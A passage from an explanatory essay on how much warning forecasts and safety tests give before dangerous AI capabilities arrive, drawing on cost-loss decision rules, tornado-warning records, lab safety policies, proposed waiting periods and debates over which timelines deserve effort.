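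speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in labour)

so methods that improve three times as fast require labour that is nine times as productive. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps 10 by now, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

The match between 10 and 12 is encouraging, but staff polls are weak evidence. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's February risk report concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing, and partly because people are bad at judging this kind of effect. METR also treated the October polls as very loose evidence. The formula also magnifies errors. If the true overall acceleration is 1.4, the same assumptions give a speed-up in labour of only about 3.2 times.

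Well-informed people had very different expectations of this number. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in its report on Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz had not expected a figure of 2 to surprise anyone.

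#### A threshold met by forecast

A benchmark trend shows acceleration only after the research behind it has finished. Anthropic's policy avoids this delay by allowing expected progress to count. In its first filing, in October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

The drawback is that the declaration itself becomes a forecast, which can be wrong in the usual ways and which outsiders can't score. METR saw forecasts of how future models would perform but could not publish them, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

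## How much warning would persistent uncertainty leave?

Even if uncertainty stays wide, people can have enough warning as long as they act on a modest chance of arrival instead of waiting for a confident forecast, though they will often be ready too early. But if a capability could arrive at any time with no sign of getting closer, forecasts will never provide any warning, so there is no reason to delay any worthwhile preparation.

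Warning time is the time between when a forecast or test justifies action and when the capability arrives. It depends partly on the forecast and partly on how small a chance people are willing to act on.

### How likely is likely enough?

Meteorologists use the cost-loss rule to decide when to act. Suppose protection costs *C* whether or not bad weather comes, and bad weather costs an unprotected person *L*. If the chance of bad weather is *p*, doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so protection is worthwhile when

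p > C/L

Paying snow crews $4,000 in overtime to prevent $1 million of losses is worthwhile whenever the chance of snow exceeds 0.4%. The loss figure should include only the loss that protection would prevent. An ECMWF paper, *Predictability and economic value*, uses this cost-loss model to show how people can turn probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. Two people with the same forecast may rightly act at very different probabilities because their costs and losses differ.

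When preparations take a long time, planners can apply the rule to the chance that the event arrives before they could finish. This is only a rule of thumb, because if the event does arrive that soon, they won't be ready. Planners who start when the chance reaches 20% will be late one time in five, even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, so anyone who can't accept that risk would need to start sooner.

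*Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, by Jewson, Scher and Messori, adds the option of waiting for a better forecast to the cost-loss model. Take the earlier example of a forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance and expects the next piece of news to change that to 60% (with probability 0.4) or 10% (with probability 0.6). Suppose protection costs a fifth of the loss, *L*. Protecting now costs 0.20*L*. Waiting, then protecting only if the forecast rises, has an expected cost of 0.4 × 0.20*L* + 0.6 × 0.10*L* = 0.14*L*.

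So waiting is better if late protection works as well as early protection. If it prevents only half the loss, the average cost of waiting rises to 0.26*L*, and acting now is better. Waiting also gains nothing if both possible forecasts are above 20%, since both would lead to the same decision.

### Missed tornadoes and false alarms

US National Weather Service tornado warnings illustrate the effect of demanding stronger evidence before warning people. Brooks and Correia (2018), in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, analysed 31 years of warnings. As forecasting improved between 1986 and 2011, the share of tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance rose from about a quarter to 70%. The time those advance warnings gave people to shelter hardly changed, averaging 18.8 minutes.

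After a series of tornadoes in the spring of 2011, including a deadly one in Joplin, Missouri, official reviews called for fewer false alarms. From 2013 to 2016, forecasters warned of only about half of tornadoes in advance. The average notice from 2012 to 2016 was 15.6 minutes. Brooks and Correia found that forecasters were about as good as before at telling which storms would produce tornadoes, so the drop came mainly from requiring more evidence before issuing a warning. Forecasters had also cut the typical length of a warning from 45 minutes to 30.

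*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the agency met its goal for false alarms in nine of the 12 years after 2011, but consistently missed its goals for detecting tornadoes and for lead time.

To estimate the size of the trade roughly, suppose 100 tornadoes form and each true warning covers one of them. Before the change, about 75% of warnings were false alarms, and the current goal is at most 71%.

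| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tornadoes warned of in advance | 70 | 50 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 75% | 71% |
| False alarms | 210 | 122 |

The higher threshold avoids 88 false alarms but leaves 20 more tornadoes without advance warning. That is worthwhile only if an unwarned tornado does less harm than about four false alarms. Brooks and Correia knew of no research that had estimated those harms.

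The trade was better than these totals suggest, because most of the extra tornadoes missed were weak. Bewley and colleagues found that the agency still met its lead-time goal for the most damaging ones. Nobody knows whether the most dangerous AI capabilities will also be the easiest to anticipate.

Better forecasts can reduce both kinds of error. According to *2025 In a Flash*, an annual report from the US National Severe Storms Laboratory, a new system helped forecasters alert emergency workers in Missouri more than two hours before a strong tornado in March 2025.

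False alarms can also make later warnings less useful. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add to the cost-loss model the chance *q* that people act on a warning. The expected cost after a warning is then

qC + (1 − q)pL

so the warning saves q(pL − C) compared with saying nothing. If *q* is fixed, the best threshold is still C/L. But if each false alarm makes people less likely to act next time, forecasters should wait for a somewhat higher probability before they warn.

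### Twelve months to prepare

Suppose that preparing for a dangerous AI capability takes 12 months, and that planners start when the chance of arrival within 12 months reaches 20%. If their forecast is roughly a normal distribution, the 20% point is 0.84 standard deviations before the mean, so they start when

expected wait = 12 months + 0.84 × standard deviation

They start when the expected wait is 14.5 months if the standard deviation is 3 months, and 22 months if it is 12 months. The table also applies the 20% trigger to some of the arrival models described earlier.

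| Forecast of the wait | Chance of arrival within 12 months | When preparation starts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 3 months | Rises quickly | Expected wait of 14.5 months |
| Noisy progress, two doublings a year give or take one | Rises steadily | Three doublings left, expected wait of 18 months |
| Normal, standard deviation 12 months | Rises slowly | Expected wait of 22 months |
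| Constant hazard of 10% a year | 9.5% until arrival | Never |
| Heavy tail, median wait 5 years | 17% now, 9% after five quiet years | Never |

In the first three rows, wider uncertainty makes planners start earlier without making them late more often, so they are more likely to be ready long before the capability arrives. With the wide normal forecast, they finish ten months early on average, compared with two and a half months with the narrow one.

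Overconfidence is much more dangerous than accurately stated uncertainty. Suppose forecasters state a standard deviation of 3 months when it should be 12. Planners will start when the expected wait is 14.5 months, believing their chance of being late is 20% when it is actually 42%.

Planners should also start earlier if they are unsure what AI can do now. In the noisy-progress example, suppose the measured distance to the milestone could be one doubling too long or too short. The chance of arrival within a year then reaches 20% when the measured distance is about three and a half doublings instead of three, so planners should start three months earlier.

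With a constant hazard, the chance of arrival within a year stays at 9.5%, so a plan to act when it reaches 20% is never triggered, and a plan to act at 5% is triggered immediately. Planners who wait a year for a clearer forecast run a 9.5% risk of being caught unprepared, and if the capability doesn't arrive, their forecast is the same as before. Relying on a trigger is worse with a heavy-tailed distribution, because the chance of arrival within a year keeps falling until the capability arrives.

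Forecasts would have given planners no useful warning of some past AI milestones. Most forecasts put AI passing the virology test at least five years away, but it passed within four months of those forecasts. Olympiad gold was more predictable, since traders gave it a 69% chance about a year before it happened.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the forecast. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028. That is well above the 20% threshold for a preparation that costs a fifth of the loss it prevents. The LEAP panel's median expert gives general AI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, allowing for the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century. If that chance is spread evenly, it is about 1.7% a year, which is below the threshold. The two groups would therefore disagree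 about that preparation, but both should support one that costs 1% of the loss, even though their forecasts are more than a decade apart.

### Safety margins

AI companies have tried to get warning from tests instead of forecasts. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods), and at least every three months. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from being dangerous. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had similar "early warning" tests, after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic later extended its maximum interval between tests from three months to six.

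How long such a margin lasts depends on the pace of progress. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixfold margin lasts about nine months. If the pace doubles, so that compute grows a hundredfold a year, the margin lasts less than five months. The pace also determines how much compute grows between tests held at fixed times. At the faster pace, effective compute would grow tenfold between six-monthly tests, exceeding the margin, so a company also needs a rule based on compute.

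A warning margin has to cover preparation time, measurement error and sudden jumps. Suppose people want 12 months' notice before METR's 50% task time horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours. At 131 days per doubling, 12 months is 2.8 doublings. A single new model can add 1.3 doublings, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on METR's estimates, and the measured horizon could be another 1.2 doublings too low. In the worst case, the warning needs to come 5.3 doublings early, at a measured horizon of about 50 hours.

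METR's latest tests put the leading models' time horizon at about a working week, so the alarm should go off soon. At the faster pace, with the horizon doubling every 89 days, it should have gone off when the horizon reached about 20 hours. An alarm that allows for all of this uncertainty would go off very early, and many people would call it false.

Margins also work only if AI reaches the alarm level before the dangerous one. If the danger depends on a single new idea, the tests may show nothing unusual until AI is already dangerous.

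### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific action if a test shows that a model has a specific ability, so nobody has to forecast when a model will gain that ability. For example, a company might promise to stop training a model that can help people make biological weapons until the company has better security.

A company that makes such a promise needs at least as much warning as the safeguards take to build, unless it is willing to stop until they are ready. In that case it needs no warning, because stopping gives it time to build them.

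Competition makes promises to stop hard to believe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that might all prefer a slower race but fear losing if they slow down alone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing".

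These promises also depend on tests that can detect the ability, and evaluators often disagree about whether an AI has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting the US government block models that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports this but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, would rather limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research.

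A fixed waiting period avoids some of those judgements. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a model. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. It could keep training the model, because banning training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

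This gives evaluators some time even if the new model is a complete surprise. Someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough for the rule to apply. And while 90 days might be enough time to find a danger, it might not be enough to prepare a country for it.

### Standing preparation

Some preparations are useful no matter when the capability arrives. Companies can protect their models from theft, evaluators can keep staff inside those companies, and governments can maintain the ability to respond to an epidemic. People can judge each preparation by comparing its yearly cost with the loss it would be expected to prevent that year. If there is a 10% chance of the loss each year, a preparation that would halve it is worth keeping if its yearly cost is less than about 5% of the full loss.

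This is the most natural response to a constant hazard, and it doesn't require anyone to notice that AI is getting close to a milestone. It works less well for expensive measures that people can't sustain for long, or for safeguards that developers have to redesign for every new kind of model.

### Slowing down

Slowing AI progress adds warning time under every model of arrival. At half the speed, three doublings take three years instead of 18 months. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, halving it from 10% to 5% doubles the expected wait from 10 years to 20, though people still get no sign that the capability is close.

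On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

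Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the effects, and so did *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Fully automated AI research: about 2 weeks. Superintelligence: 37 days |
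| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | Superintelligence: 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new frontier model | Fully automated AI research: about 2 months. Automation of nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they slow the cycle in which each AI model helps build the next. Researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, and this limits the slowdown. These figures all come from one model with very uncertain inputs, so the agreement between the two analyses is weak evidence that they are right.

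By these estimates, even a 60-day wait would provide only about a third of the 12 months in the example above. Amodei had hoped for much more in an earlier essay, quoted by Gould and Bostock, which argued that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

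Anthropic could use the six-week delay to improve its security before the new model existed, which is the kind of preparation the cost-loss rule recommends, so it is somewhat unfair to judge the delay by how far it postpones dangerous capabilities. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic gained six weeks. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* asked whether Anthropic might be using the time for later stages of training other models, as it would have done anyway.

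### The costs of acting early

The biggest drawback of slowing down is that it delays AI's benefits. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He supports slowing down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

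The AI Futures Project disagrees. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, an international agreement is probably necessary. The project favors pausing AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one. If China refused, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

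A pause could also be hard to reverse. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that investment drives much of AI's current progress and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period of low funding and slow progress. On this view, pausing over a false alarm could delay AI progress by decades. People who accept this argument should require a higher probability of danger before supporting a pause, but they could still support modest preparations at a much lower probability.

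Preparations can also go out of date. Toby Ord, who recommends a wide range of dates for transformative AI, points out that large language models didn't exist nine years ago. Safeguards for today's models may not suit those of 2035. Some policies can do harm if AI takes longer than expected. Ord's example is US limits on chip exports to China. These could slow China for a few years, but they could also give it a reason to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it would have had 13 years to do so.

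These are good reasons to put off some measures, particularly expensive ones that people could still introduce quickly, but weaker reasons to wait for better forecasts. Forecasts of arrival dates have mostly not become clearer in time to help, and Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive. By then, he argues, only blunt and hasty responses would be left. He compares a minister who picks whichever date is most convenient to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

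### Which dates deserve the most effort?

Ord advises spreading effort across early and late dates. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. Founding an organisation or training new researchers can take just as long, but the eventual benefit can be many times the effort put in. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be their best about half the time after accounting for AI's uncertain timing.

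One reader, who gave fully automated AI research a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, replied that most people should still focus on early dates. The reader argued that work aimed at early dates does more good because fewer people are doing it, the risks are greater if AI arrives early, and it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's. Such work would also remain fairly useful if AI came late, whereas work aimed at late dates tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

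The last of these claims matters a great deal. Let *p* be the chance of an early arrival. Suppose a project aimed at early dates is worth *a* if AI comes early and keeps a share *r* of that value if AI comes late. A long-term project is worth *b* if AI comes late and nothing otherwise. The early project is better when

a × (p + (1 − p)r) > b × (1 − p)

The table shows how valuable the early project has to be, compared with the long-term one, for the two to be equally good.

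| Chance of early arrival | Early project worthless if AI comes late | Early project keeps half its value |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Ord) | 4 times as valuable | 1.3 times |
| 50% (the reader) | Equally valuable | 0.7 times |

With Ord's probability, keeping half the value reduces the requirement from 4 times to 1.3 times. Most plausible revisions to the forecast would change it less. The disagreement is clearly about more than dates, although the two people were forecasting slightly different things and real projects don't divide so neatly.

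Some work keeps its value longer than other work. Better security and tests would probably still help in 2035, but a campaign designed for one legislature and one year might not. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) gives a median for superintelligence of perhaps early 2028 and recommends that kind of campaign, arguing that most non-technical people working on AI safety should try to get AI companies or governments to slow development sharply, or pause it, within 6 to 12 months. This makes sense given Jurkovic's forecast, but it would be a poor use of their time given Ord's.

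Neither side needs to prepare only for early dates or only for late ones. The first few people preparing for an early arrival can usually achieve more than the next hundred, so even someone who thinks early dates matter most should want some people working on late ones. Ord thinks AI safety specialists may already give early dates more than their share of effort, but that governments, universities and civil society should do more to prepare for them.
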